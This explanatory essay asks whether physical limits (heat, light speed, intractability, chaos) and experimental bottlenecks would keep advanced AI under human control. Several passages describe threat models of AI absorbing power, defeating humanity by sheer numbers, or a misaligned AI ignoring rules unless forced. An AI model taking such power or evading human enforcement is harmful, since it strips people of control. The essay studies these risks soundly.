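# Do the limits that bind humans also bind advanced AI, and would they keep humans in charge?

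## What does it mean to say that AI will follow the same rules as humans?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that would match or outdo people at most kinds of mental work. Researchers disagree about who would be in charge in a world with such systems. Some point out that AI, however clever, faces many of the same constraints as people. It runs on chips that draw power and give off heat, it has to wait for experiments to finish, and it operates among people, firms and governments with plans of their own. On this view, advanced AI will look much like human activity carried out faster and on a larger scale, and people will stay in charge. Critics accept much of this description but reject the conclusion that people will stay in charge.

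In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) boiled the debate down to whether AI is normal. The term comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider normal despite their large effects, and describe AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of.

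### The argument in steps

The reasoning from shared limits to human control is easier to test with its steps apart:

1. Physics binds every system.
2. Every agent acts among other agents, laws and markets.
3. AI differs from people only in speed and number.
4. Humans have kept control of fast and large things before.

Therefore humans will keep control of AI.

The first two premises place AI under constraints that people already live with, but shared constraints do not decide who comes out ahead. Two armies fight under the same gravity and two firms compete under the same contract law, yet one side can still lose everything. The argument therefore depends mostly on premises 3 and 4. If AI differs from people only in speed and number, then earlier fast and large things are a fair guide to it, and a good record with them is a reason to expect similar results with AI. This inference weakens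 the less AI resembles those earlier cases.

On speed, supporters have in mind cases like a nuclear reactor. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that parts of the process run too quickly for any operator, so engineers give those parts to narrow automatic tools while people keep control of the whole plant. On size, the obvious precedent is the large organisation. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, remarks in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) that companies and governments can already do mental work far beyond any individual. But they consist of people, so their record is better evidence of how humans control other humans than of how humans control machines.

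### What humans would be keeping

The argument has to show that humans would remain dominant, meaning that humans collectively would still decide what happens to the Earth and to other species, as they do now. This requires more than control in the sense of an operator's ability to stop or correct a particular system. No person or government holds this dominance alone. Humans could lose it even if every machine obeyed its owner, for instance if owners handed over one decision after another because the machines made better ones.

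In *Superintelligence*, a short 2009 essay that shares its title with his later book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom credited humans' dominant position to their brains rather than to muscles or teeth. He argued that every invention and theory first had to pass through a human mind. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the word "intelligence" and prefer to ask about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them the power to alter the climate.

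Power in this sense depends on access, resources and allies as well as on capability, which is what a system can do when it has the means and the opportunity. An AI system may be capable of designing a working factory, but to get the factory built it also needs money, land, permits and people willing to do the work.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They describe the fear of AI as a fear that growing capability will lead to growing power, and growing power to a loss of human control. People who expect AI far beyond human level tend to doubt that anyone could keep such a system from gaining power, so they focus on alignment, which means making the system's aims match what its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by limiting how much power a capable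 system acquires.

Bostrom's emphasis on brains is closer to their emphasis on tools than it looks, because tools are a product of thinking. The two camps disagree about whose power grows once AI does the thinking. If AI is a tool, its power belongs to whoever uses it. *Control Inversion*, an essay that Jack Clark (2025) discussed in *Import AI 435*, takes the opposite position in its subtitle: superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

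### Limits that nature sets and limits that people enforce

"The same rules" can mean two different things. One is physical constraints, which are limits of nature or mathematics that no agent can break, such as the speed of light. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, lists many of these limits. Some come from fundamental physics, such as the minimum energy needed to erase information, and some from logic and the theory of computation. Others are practical, such as the time it takes to build things or to run experiments that nobody can simulate well enough.

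Premise 1 is therefore true, and a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. But Genewein and colleagues add that their list does not make it easy to predict whether such a system could cure ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. This makes the premise much less reassuring, because a limit shared by humans and AI matters in a contest between them only if one of them is close to it.

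Human brains also have biological limits, such as the size of the skull and the speed of nerve cells. A machine could obey the same laws of physics without sharing these limits. Bostrom pointed out that human brain power, unlike the speed of light, is not a fixed constant. He estimated that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, which would break no law of physics.

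Social constraints, by contrast, hold because other agents enforce them or depend on them, as with law, property, reputation and competition. Hanson, an economist, writes in his Quillette essay that the threat of punishment and disapproval is the main reason people rarely break the law or seize one another's property, and that ingrained kindness plays a smaller part. He finds this reassuring because the same threats could restrain an AI with no human kindness.

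His account also shows how a social constraint could fail. Unlike gravity, it has to be enforced, so somebody must notice the breach and be able to impose a penalty the offender wants to avoid. A social constraint can also survive but stop serving the people who made it. For example, AI systems might strictly enforce contracts among themselves, and humans who owned little would gain nothing from that.

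Many practical obstacles combine natural limits with human rules. A drug may take months to show its effect in a patient, and greater intelligence cannot shorten that time unless someone learns to simulate the body accurately. The requirement to test the drug on patients before selling it is a rule that a legislature could repeal. Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on obstacles that people maintain. For example, they expect that societies will not allow AI developers to rapidly scale up experiments on people and organisations.

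In a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems". If so, a system could not escape them merely by improving its own design. But to the extent that a limit only "should be" in place, someone still has to build and maintain it, so premise 2 is partly a forecast about human effort.

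### Faster, more numerous or different in kind

According to Premise 3, AI differs from people only in speed and number. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) provides the terms usually used to test this claim. He defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field of interest, and he distinguishes three forms. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, a 2018 paper on deliberately limiting AI, quotes his definitions.

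A speed superintelligence can do everything that a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is an emulation, a software copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his passage, in which an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a brain reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. If a friend dropped a teacup, the faster mind could read a couple of scientific papers before the cup reached the carpet. The example also shows a physical constraint, because thinking faster does not make the cup fall any sooner.

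A collective superintelligence is a group of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* calls corporations the closest existing thing, although Bostrom reserves the term for something much stronger than any present human group. An example would be a research company with millions of AI workers, coordinated well enough to outperform every existing laboratory.

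Speeding up a worker has a different effect from adding more workers. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one person would at normal speed. Adding workers helps most when a job splits into parts that many people can do at once.

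A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom compares this to roughly the difference between humans and other animals. A dog could not draft a contract even if it had a thousand years or worked with a thousand other dogs. Similarly, a quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. If such a system is possible, premise 3 is false as a general statement about AI.

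Bostrom nevertheless regards the three forms as equivalent in a sense that matters in practice, because each could eventually create the others. *Superintelligence 5* describes this as having the same indirect reach, although the forms are good at different tasks and so differ in direct reach. A very fast emulation, for instance, might spend what felt to it like centuries designing a better kind of mind.

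This is a serious difficulty for premise 3. AI that is at first only faster and more numerous than humans could still build successors that think better, so the premise could be true of the first advanced systems and false of later ones. But the equivalence depends on two conditions. A fast mind must obtain chips, energy and experimental results before it can build its successor, and "eventually" might be a long time. It must also be possible for a mind to differ from a human one in the way that a human mind differs from a dog's, or greater speed cannot lead to a better kind of mind.

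Even human-level AI would fit premise 3 only roughly. Genewein and colleagues observe that a digital system can be copied along with its memories, and that many copies can share what each has learned, which no human team can do. The number of AI instances could also become extreme. Effective computing power has grown about tenfold a year over the past decade, by their estimate. If that continued for another ten years, the total would rise ten-billion-fold, so for every AI instance that can run today, there could be more instances than there are people. Bostrom thought in 2009 that better designs and learning methods might matter more than raw processing power, though he conceded that they were harder to predict.

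### Who disputes which premise

The critics reject different premises. Bostrom rejects premise 3, as do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI safety researchers who expect superhuman AI to kill humanity if anyone builds it with present methods. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die", a line Hanson quotes to oppose it. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, grants premise 3 for the sake of argument but denies premise 4, because he thinks AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity by sheer numbers.

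Answering one of these objections may not answer the other. The physicist David Deutsch holds that human understanding is universal, meaning that a person could grasp anything that any mind can, given enough time and memory. If he is right, the comparison between people and dogs fails, which removes much of the case that AI could differ from humans in kind. Karnofsky's objection would still apply, because an army can defeat its enemy without understanding anything that the enemy could never understand.

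The writers who stress continuity or limits are also divided. Hanson expects law and competition to shape AI, but he does not promise that humans will stay in charge. He allows that AI systems might obey every rule and still gradually accumulate more wealth than people, who would live comfortably but "might no longer be at the center of running our civilization". He goes further in his contribution to *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, by Brin, Hanson, Godwin and others, where he calls AI our descendants and notes that people have long accepted that descendants will grow more powerful than their ancestors and win conflicts with them. He also doesn't picture a familiar pace of life. In a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he expects that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, may one day double every few months. Hanson thus defends something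 close to premise 2 but leaves the conclusion open.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that the physical world and human institutions would slow even a very intelligent system, but he does not conclude from this that the danger is small. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he regrets that AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions by 2025 and 2026.

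That leaves Narayanan and Kapoor as the clearest defenders of the conclusion, and they reach it without premise 3. They think it is inaccurate to treat AI as a humanlike intelligence, and they use earlier technologies as their precedents. The blogger oliviahelens objects to this step in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. She reads them as inferring that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects will arrive gradually. Her objection has logical force, since a new kind of thing can also spread slowly. But Narayanan and Kapoor have other grounds for expecting control, including the habits of institutions that deploy risky machinery.

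They also limit how far ahead their view applies. The 2025 essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than at the time of writing, but they say "we do not know" what comes after it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

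## Which physical limits bind any intelligence, and how far away are they?

The physical limits that people and machines share would keep AI close to human performance only if those limits were just above it. Four come up often in this debate: heat and the speed of light, which restrict the brain or computer doing the thinking, and intractable problems and chaos, which restrict what any thinker can achieve.

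### Heat

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. A bit, which is a single 0 or 1, may have either value before erasure but has one fixed value afterwards, so the memory becomes more orderly. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder cannot fall, so erasure must release heat into the surroundings. The minimum heat per bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

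The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026). At Landauer's limit, 20 watts would allow about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. Comparing this with chips requires a guess at how many bits each operation erases. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the number at about ten for simple arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, because two numbers go in and only one comes out. On that basis, 20 watts could support 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second. The same note gives the efficiency of current chips as about 10¹³ operations per joule, so on 20 watts they perform 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, over three million times fewer than the limit allows.

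The brain is also far from Landauer's limit. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts. If one of these calculations is roughly equivalent to one chip operation, which is a crude assumption, the brain is a hundred times more efficient than current chips but still tens of thousands of times less efficient than the limit allows. A machine can also make up for poor efficiency by drawing more power, which a brain can't do because a body has to feed and cool it. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, uses 700 watts.

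Engineers will run into practical obstacles well before they reach Landauer's limit. Random thermal motion can flip a bit held in place by too little energy, so a reliable switch needs a safety margin. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the minimum energy for error-free digital logic at about 100 kT per switch, roughly 140 times Landauer's limit. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so they could operate below that minimum. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) describes an experiment on the most common kind of computer memory, in which researchers counted the individual electrons that store each bit. Erasing a bit took more energy than Landauer's limit even when they took practically unlimited time, because the cell cannot start the process in thermal equilibrium.

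*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a central estimate that the present type of chip could become 200 times more energy-efficient than the H100, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way. The estimate multiplies the lowest plausible energy per switch by the number of switches in an arithmetic operation, then adds the energy used to charge the wires between transistors, which probably accounts for most of the power that modern chips use. Efficiency has recently doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace chips would reach this limit in about two decades.

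Computers may also be able to avoid Landauer's limit, because it applies to erasing information rather than to computing itself. A reversible computer keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs from its outputs, so it need not erase anything. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes this as the only way to escape the limit and says physicists know of no other fundamental minimum for the energy such a machine would use. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate because such designs are very hard to build with present chip technology.

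### The speed of light

The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second, and light is 2.5 million times faster. At that speed, a nerve signal takes slightly over a millisecond to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide, and light covers about 375 kilometres in the same time. So in principle, a machine several hundred kilometres across could pass signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does.

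Thinking faster uses up this advantage. Bostrom gives the example of a brain emulation that runs a million times faster than a person. Light needs about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth, which would feel like about 19 hours to the emulation, and a reply would take as long again. Even a message across a one-kilometre campus would seem to take about three seconds. The whole machine would have to fit within about 40 centimetres for signals to cross it as quickly, by its own sense of time, as they cross a human brain.

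The speed of light already constrains chip designers. Ho and colleagues point out that light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of the H100's clock. Spacing the wires further apart would save energy, but signals would take too long to arrive.

A mind that was both very fast and spread across the planet could therefore not think as a single mind. It would resemble a group of people who write each other letters, and each part would have to act on its own judgement or wait for a reply. This would limit coordination among AI systems, and their opponents might exploit it. But the delay is long only compared with the machine's own thoughts. People take about a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light, and in that time a signal at light speed can travel halfway around the Earth and back.

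### Problems that are hard for everyone

Some problems become unmanageable as they grow, no matter who works on them. Computational complexity theory studies how fast the work increases. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which may take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of those it can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems are much harder to solve than to check.

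Suppose a problem consists of n yes-or-no choices and nobody knows a better method than trying every combination. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. A computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time.

The technologist Ramez Naam used this kind of growth to argue against runaway AI. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind might rise with the square of its intelligence, and calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The essayist Gwern sets out the wider argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The argument is that most tasks that matter are hard in the technical sense, so the best agent solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals and gains only slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long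 run.

Gwern disputes all of these steps. Proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, while in practice a good approximation is often enough. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a classic hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. An agent can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that a robot that navigates poorly can find its way. Complexity theory also deliberately ignores constant factors, so two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one works thousands of times faster.

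Small advantages can also decide a contest. No human or machine can calculate a whole game of chess, yet Gwern works out from their ratings that the best chess program of 2016 would score about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, at his peak. Over a five-game match, the program's chance of winning rises to 99.8 per cent. An AI could beat Naam's figure of 70 per cent simply by copying itself.

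These replies work better for some problems than for others. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, discusses that year's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for certain problems, guaranteeing even a fairly good answer is as hard as finding the best one. But that result concerns worst cases, so methods that usually do well may still exist. Approximation doesn't help against encryption, because a nearly correct key is useless. The attacker has to change the problem instead, and Gwern notes that America's National Security Agency has done so by stealing keys and by tampering with computers during shipping.

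AI has begun to change what is known about which problems are intractable. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned a basic logic puzzle: deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. It held that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). In October 2026 AI models at two companies disproved it, one of them with the method in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The other method, from OpenAI, has no practical value. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it still amounts to trying every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

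AI models have also proved that some limits are real. In November both companies proved an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports. His *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) put the chance that P and NP themselves differ at 96 per cent. The next day, OpenAI proved a limit on matrix multiplication, as Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) recounts. Matrices are tables of numbers, and neural networks spend much of their time multiplying large ones. For matrices with n rows and n columns, the work must grow roughly as n to the power 9/4, so no future AI, however intelligent, will find a method whose work grows more slowly.

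Complexity limits would not protect humans from advanced AI. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson observes that if P and NP differ, the resulting limit plausibly applies to human brains as much as to computers. To defeat humanity, machines would only need better rules of thumb than people use, not perfect solutions to hard problems.

### Chaos

Some things are hard to predict even with unlimited computing power. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a writer trained in computational neuroscience, argues that AI will soon reach limits, including how predictable the world is, and concludes that the danger is smaller than many people think. Chaotic systems are the clearest case for this view.

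In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting point grows exponentially. If the error doubles every period T, an initial error e grows to e × 2^(t/T) after time t. The forecast stops being useful once the error reaches some size E, so it lasts for T × log₂(E/e). Making the measurement a thousand times more precise therefore adds T × log₂(1,000), or about ten doubling times, and making it a million times more precise adds only about twenty.

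If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, for example, instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by about twenty days. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms. Greater intelligence can help to build better instruments, but it cannot change how fast these errors grow.

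But chaos is only one reason forecasts fail. A forecaster may also misunderstand how the system works or overlook available evidence, and a better mind could correct both mistakes. Nobody knows how much of the error in forecasting wars, elections and markets comes from human shortcomings and how much is irreducible. Contests between human and AI forecasters offer some evidence.

An agent may also be able to control what it cannot predict. Gwern cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Someone balancing a broom on one hand cannot predict which way it will lean in a minute, but can keep it upright by watching and correcting. This takes very little force, because an unstable system responds strongly to small pushes. Quick reactions help a great deal, so chaos may limit two agents to about the same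 forecasting horizon and still let the faster one control the system better. But von Neumann was talking about the weather, and more than seventy years later nobody can steer a hurricane.

### Estimates of the remaining room

Forethought has tried to estimate the total distance between AI in 2025 and its physical limits. It measures that distance in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently software uses it. Halving the computation a program needs to reach the same result counts as doubling effective compute.

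To estimate how far software could improve, Forethought starts by comparing AI training with human learning. It assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. It guessed that training OpenAI's GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹, assuming that the jump from GPT-4 would match the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If an operation is equally useful in both, AI training is 100,000 times less efficient than human learning. The brain is probably not the best possible learner either, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution finds its designs by blind search. Forethought therefore multiplies the gap by a further 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, a range it takes from a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. The middle of the resulting range is an improvement of about a trillion-fold (10¹²).

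Forethought adopts the 200-fold estimate for improving the present type of chip, and allows a total improvement of about a million-fold if designers approach Landauer's limit. It bases its figure for chip production on energy. It estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and that this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these two increases would allow roughly 100,000 times as much computing. Capturing all of the Sun's output would multiply that by another billion.

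Multiplying the three estimates gives about 10²³ times more effective compute with energy collected on Earth, and about 10³² times more with the Sun's entire output.

Forethought calls its work a rough research note, and the software estimate is the weakest part. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson concedes that the allowance for unspecified further improvements is "especially ungrounded". He had estimated the gains beyond the brain's efficiency by asking various people to guess their size, then having others review the results. The assumption that an operation in a brain is worth the same as one in a chip is also little more than a convenience. The chip estimate assumes engineers could nearly reach Landauer's limit, but the reliability floor of 100 kT per switch would remove about two of the estimate's six factors of ten. Reversible computing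 could more than make up for that loss.

Even if the software estimate were a million times too high, the total for Earth would still be 10¹⁷, which leaves a great deal of room. However, Forethought sets aside human constraints, and it warns that diminishing returns, regulation or other factors could slow progress long before AI reaches the physical limits. Its estimates describe how far AI could go, but they don't show that it will get there or how long experiments and factories would take.

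It is also unclear what so much computing would achieve. If a problem can be solved only by trying every combination, 10²³ times more computing lets a system handle about 76 more yes-or-no choices. More computing hardly improves predictions of a chaotic system once the measurements are the limiting factor. A trillion-fold gain in effective compute is therefore very different from a trillion-fold gain in what a system can do, and nobody knows how capability grows with compute over such a range.

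### When shared limits produce similar results

A shared limit makes two agents perform alike when both are already close to it. A careful child can draw every game of noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child. There would likewise be no room for improvement in forecasting the weather far beyond the point where chaos makes it unpredictable.

Human performance often stops at biological limits, and the physical limits in those cases are thousands or millions of times further out. Machines can move towards those physical limits while people stay where they are. In chess, for example, programs beat people even though both play by the same rules and the game is intractable for both.

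Premise 1 therefore does not support the idea that AI will perform about as well as people do. The tasks that bring power, such as engineering, strategy and persuasion, probably leave more room to improve on human performance than noughts and crosses does, but less than chess. We cannot work out from physics how close people already are to the best possible performance in them.

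## How much would experiments, energy and factories slow a faster mind?

Physics leaves AI a lot of room to improve, but a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for cells to grow and concrete to set. If such waiting makes up most of the work in science and industry, faster thinking will change the world at something like the usual pace, and people will have time to respond. They will have much less time if clever planning can avoid most of the waiting.

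### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much more a business would produce if it added one worker or one machine and changed nothing else. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed asking the same question about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, the marginal returns to intelligence are low when something else limits progress on a task.

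Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He lists what would limit them. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments cannot start until earlier ones finish. Data may be scarce. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei is not sure superintelligent physicists would do drastically better. Living bodies are so complex that researchers struggle to isolate the effect of any one part. Laws and habits also cause delay, and the laws of physics set the outer limit.

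He still expects enormous changes, and guesses that powerful AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100, including the elimination of most cancer. He argues that a few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology, and that a lack of talent delays them more than a lack of equipment. The same researchers often make several of these discoveries, sometimes in projects that nobody thought promising. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes.

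The CRISPR case is weaker evidence than it looks, because hindsight makes it easy to pick out the idea that worked. A researcher in the 1990s might have had to test many other odd features of bacteria before finding the useful one.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. Both would require at least a hundred times the human pace. But in one year nearly everything would have to work the first time, while ten years leave time for several rounds of experiments, each with a huge number running in parallel.

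Amodei argues that drug trials don't rule out even the slower timetable. He says trials take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well and won approval in nine months.

### How intelligent an AI does Amodei expect?

Amodei returned to the subject in a February 2026 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, which *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026) discusses. He spoke of "diminishing returns to intelligence" and doubted that a "Machine God" would be much better than 100 million geniuses at problems such as those in biology, where somebody has to try things out. In chess and Go, by contrast, he thinks the ceiling for intelligence is extremely high.

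That year, Amodei's readers argued over whether he expects superintelligence in the strong sense, meaning a mind that could quickly get around obstacles people regard as fixed. Doubters said the achievements he lists are too modest for such a mind. Others replied that millions of fast geniuses would already meet the usual definitions of superintelligence, and that Amodei expects the world to change more slowly than his critics do.

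A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* made the related objection that Amodei seems to assume, without argument, that AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei does address this in a footnote. He thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish. This answer works only if returns diminish soon after human level, which his critics deny.

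Some of the slowness Amodei expects is also a matter of choice. He told Douthat that an AI that did not have to care about people could perhaps go to Mars and build a society of automated factories. His maximum speed is for changing human society "in a human and humane way". In his essay, he counts human rules as a limit because an aligned AI would not want to break laws or hurt people. A misaligned AI would also have to wait for cells to grow, but it would wait for a regulator only if somebody could force it to.

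### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the slowest necessary step of a process. The formula for its effect bears the name of Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer brings limited gains. Suppose a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster. The speedup of the whole job is then

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

However large s becomes, the speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

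Take a research project that lasts 100 weeks, with 60 weeks of thinking and 40 of experiments:

| What changes | Weeks of thinking | Weeks of experiments | Total weeks | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 100 | 1 |
| Thinking becomes 100 times faster | 0.6 | 40 | 40.6 | 2.5 |
| Better planning also halves the experiments | 0.6 | 20 | 20.6 | 4.9 |
| Ten experiments also run at once | 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 | 38 |

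Once thinking is 100 times faster, making it infinitely fast would save only about four more days. Nearly all further gains would come from spending less time on experiments.

The last row assumes that no experiment depends on another's result. If half of the remaining 20 weeks had to run in sequence, the project would take 11.6 weeks and the speedup would fall from 38 to less than 9.

The same arithmetic explains why Amodei thinks a tenfold speedup is likely but a hundredfold speedup in a single year is very doubtful. The AI would have to cut the experiments from 40 weeks to 9.4 to finish this project ten times sooner, and to 0.4 weeks, or less than three days, to finish it a hundred times sooner. The dispute is therefore about how far the AI's thinking can replace or rearrange experiments.

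### Replacing experiments with thought

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a supplement to their book on the danger of superhuman AI, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare this to a shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip from 180 minutes to 72, again a 2.5-fold speedup.

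But they think this comparison overstates the bottleneck, because a scientist can often shorten the experiments by thinking better, while driving better doesn't shorten a shopper's hour in the shop. Sometimes existing data already contain the answer. A researcher may also find a faster test, run many unreliable tests side by side and combine the results, or test many things in one complicated experiment and separate the effects afterwards. An engineer with ten plausible theories might skip the tests and build a device that works whichever theory is true.

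Several of these methods require much more thinking, which a fast mind can do quickly. Suppose that halving the experiments in the 100-week project took ten times as much thinking. A human team would need 600 weeks of thought to save 20 weeks in the laboratory, so it would not try. A mind 100 times faster would do the same thinking in six weeks, and the project would take 26 weeks instead of 40.6.

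Human engineers already work differently when tests are expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that software developers try things constantly and fix what breaks, while people who build space probes spend years getting a design right and put as many instruments on board as they can.

Their historical examples are less convincing. Researchers on the Human Genome Project used better methods to map most of the genome in the last two years, which shows that people can ease a bottleneck when they work on it. But those methods took over a decade to arrive, and the project finished only two years ahead of its 15-year schedule.

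Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Einstein's general theory of relativity, which was published years before its famous test during the solar eclipse of 1919. They argue that the delay did not slow progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, and careful thinkers could see that it was right. But this example favours their argument, because physics has so few general laws that a small amount of data can settle a great deal. Many details of biology are accidents of evolution. Nobody could work out from general laws which proteins a particular parasite makes, so researchers have to examine the parasite.

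Simulation could replace some of this observation. The essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* objects that a simulation is only as good as the assumptions people put into it, citing robots that learn in simulation and then fail in the real world. Yudkowsky and Soares cite robots for the opposite view, because some modern AI systems have learned to control them from simulation alone. Progress in robotics favours Yudkowsky and Soares, but engineers understand a robot's mechanics far better than anyone understands a human cell.

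### What has happened in laboratories

AI has already sped up the thinking part of some research. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes two systems that did in hours the reading, hypothesis refinement and data interpretation that would take a research team weeks or months. They were Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. Robin identified a candidate treatment for a leading cause of blindness. But the systems' proposals still needed testing. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that human experts chose which of Co-Scientist's ideas received laboratory time.

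If thinking speeds up and testing does not, untested ideas should pile up. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for science funders and policymakers is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Discovery could still speed up despite a long backlog, because someone choosing among 100 hypotheses may pick a better one to test than someone choosing among five.

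Laboratories are also trying to automate the testing. In a self-driving laboratory, machines run repeated experiments and measurements without a person at the bench. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) reports that a human usually still decides whether a proposed experiment is feasible and worth doing, and describes work on an AI agent to take over this step. Automating that decision would not speed up the chemical reactions themselves.

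The effect of AI will therefore differ widely between fields. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of mathematics, where programs such as Lean can check a formal proof automatically. An AI working on mathematics doesn't have to wait for laboratory experiments. Medicine is at the other extreme because it depends on experiments and clinical trials, although AI could at least shorten the search for suitable trial patients.

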